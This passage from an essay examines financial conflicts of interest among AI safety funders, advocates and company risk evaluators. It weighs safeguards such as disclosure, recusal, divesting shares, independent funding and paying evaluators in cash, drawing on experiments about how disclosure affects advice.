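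Companies also fund safety research directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors, including Tallinn. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists another funder, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the nonprofit's work on AI resilience. If the comparison with tobacco holds, the research these funders pay for is unlikely to contain false results, so a better check would be whether they ever support a study of when a company should stop building AI.

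### What each safeguard blocks

No single safeguard prevents all three of deliberate misstatement, motivated reasoning and selection. When a financial stake and an opinion are linked only by a common cause, money hasn't distorted the opinion, so no safeguard is needed.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some deliberate misstatement, because listeners know to check | Motivated reasoning; donors' choice of whom to fund |
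| Recusal | Misstatement and motivated reasoning by one person in one decision | Whatever that person says elsewhere; colleagues with the same interest |
| Giving shares away | Personal profit as a reason to misstate or to reason badly | The interest of a charity that keeps the shares; loyalty to the company |
| Independent funding | A grantee's fear of offending one donor; selection by that donor | The interests of the new donors; dependence on companies for access |
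| Paying risk evaluators in cash | The effect of the share price on their judgment and candour | Fear of losing the job; the company's choice of whom to hire |

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can make advice worse. In an experiment Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, students guessed the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

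Advisers who wanted an accurate guess suggested about $16 on average. Those who secretly wanted a high guess suggested about $20, and those who knew the guesser had been told they wanted a high guess suggested about $24. Guessers who had been told discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, and they earned less than guessers who knew nothing of the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for the discount they expected, and partly because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned.

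Those guessers at least knew which way their advisers wanted to push them. Someone who hears that an AI executive owns shares may not know whether to adjust the executive's estimate of the danger up or down, since David Sacks and President Trump drew opposite conclusions about whether the rules would help the companies. A useful disclosure would therefore include what would make the stake's value rise or fall, as well as its size.

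Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2013 Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported that disclosing an adviser's interest neither helped nor hurt. The same year Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. That is a reason for reporters to mention a guest's shares themselves instead of leaving it to the guest.

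The most encouraging result came in 2014, when Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down. A charity that had to print its donors' AI holdings on the cover of every report might likewise decline some grants. One participant in an online discussion wanted individual risk advocates to disclose their investments too, and admitted feeling happier about a 3% rise in a brokerage account than about news that advanced AI was further away.

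Abdalla and Abdalla don't think disclosure is enough, because it only tells people that a problem exists. They would rather cut, or at least sharply reduce, the ties between companies and the academics who study them.

Recusal works when somebody else can make the decision. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was one of six people recommending grants on the main track of Tallinn's 2025 round, in which MIRI was an applicant. That track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while a separate track with its own panel of evaluators recommended $1,561,000. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund also had its evaluators discuss applications with each other, and an applicant's friend can influence a discussion without voting. Recusal doesn't help with public debate, because a neutral person can't form Dario Amodei's opinions for him.

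Giving up shares can end a personal conflict of interest. In 2024 critics of SB 1047 pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, while the political arm of CAIS was sponsoring the bill. He gave up his stake and kept supporting the bill, which suggests the stake was not the reason for his support.

A charity that keeps donated shares takes on the donor's conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in donated Anthropic shares and is considering a $5 million grant to a campaign for a moratorium. If the campaign lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $10 million, twice the amount of the grant. The foundation could avoid this conflict by selling donated shares as soon as the lockup allows. Owners who promise to give shares away later, as the founders did in their revocable pledge, keep the same financial interest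 until they make the gift.

Independent funding deals with the charity director's problem, but someone has to supply it. In his 2025 round, Tallinn offered part of the money as matching pledges, which an organisation can claim only by raising money from other donors. One stated aim was to make recipients more independent. Of the $1.6 million for MIRI, $1.4 million was a matching pledge. If the match is one for one, MIRI has to raise $1.4 million elsewhere to collect all of it, and Tallinn then supplies a little over half of the combined $3 million.

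When only some groups refuse conflicted money, the others can become more dependent on it. A participant in the discussion about Open Philanthropy said that METR and another research organisation had mostly avoided its grants because of personal conflicts of interest. They therefore relied heavily on the few other donors, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Small donations from the public would spread the risk better, but people who answer fundraising letters may well give more to the group whose letter is most frightening. A charity that depends on these donors is no longer under pressure to spare Anthropic, but it has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

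Inside the companies, the equivalent proposal is to use cash instead of shares to pay the people who judge a model's safety. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an essay from 2024, points out that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger stands to lose a lot of money by doing so. If an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and expects a delayed release to lower the share price by 5%, she can expect to lose $100,000 by recommending the delay. If the company had paid her the same amount in cash, the recommendation would cost her nothing.

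An evaluator who held no shares in the company would still want to keep her job, and Joe Carlsmith noted when he decided to accept shares that a salary can make someone keep quiet too. A company could reduce that pressure by giving its evaluators fixed-term contracts that it can't end early over an unwelcome finding. It would also have to pay them the same whether they found a model safe or dangerous, or they would have a reason to keep finding danger.
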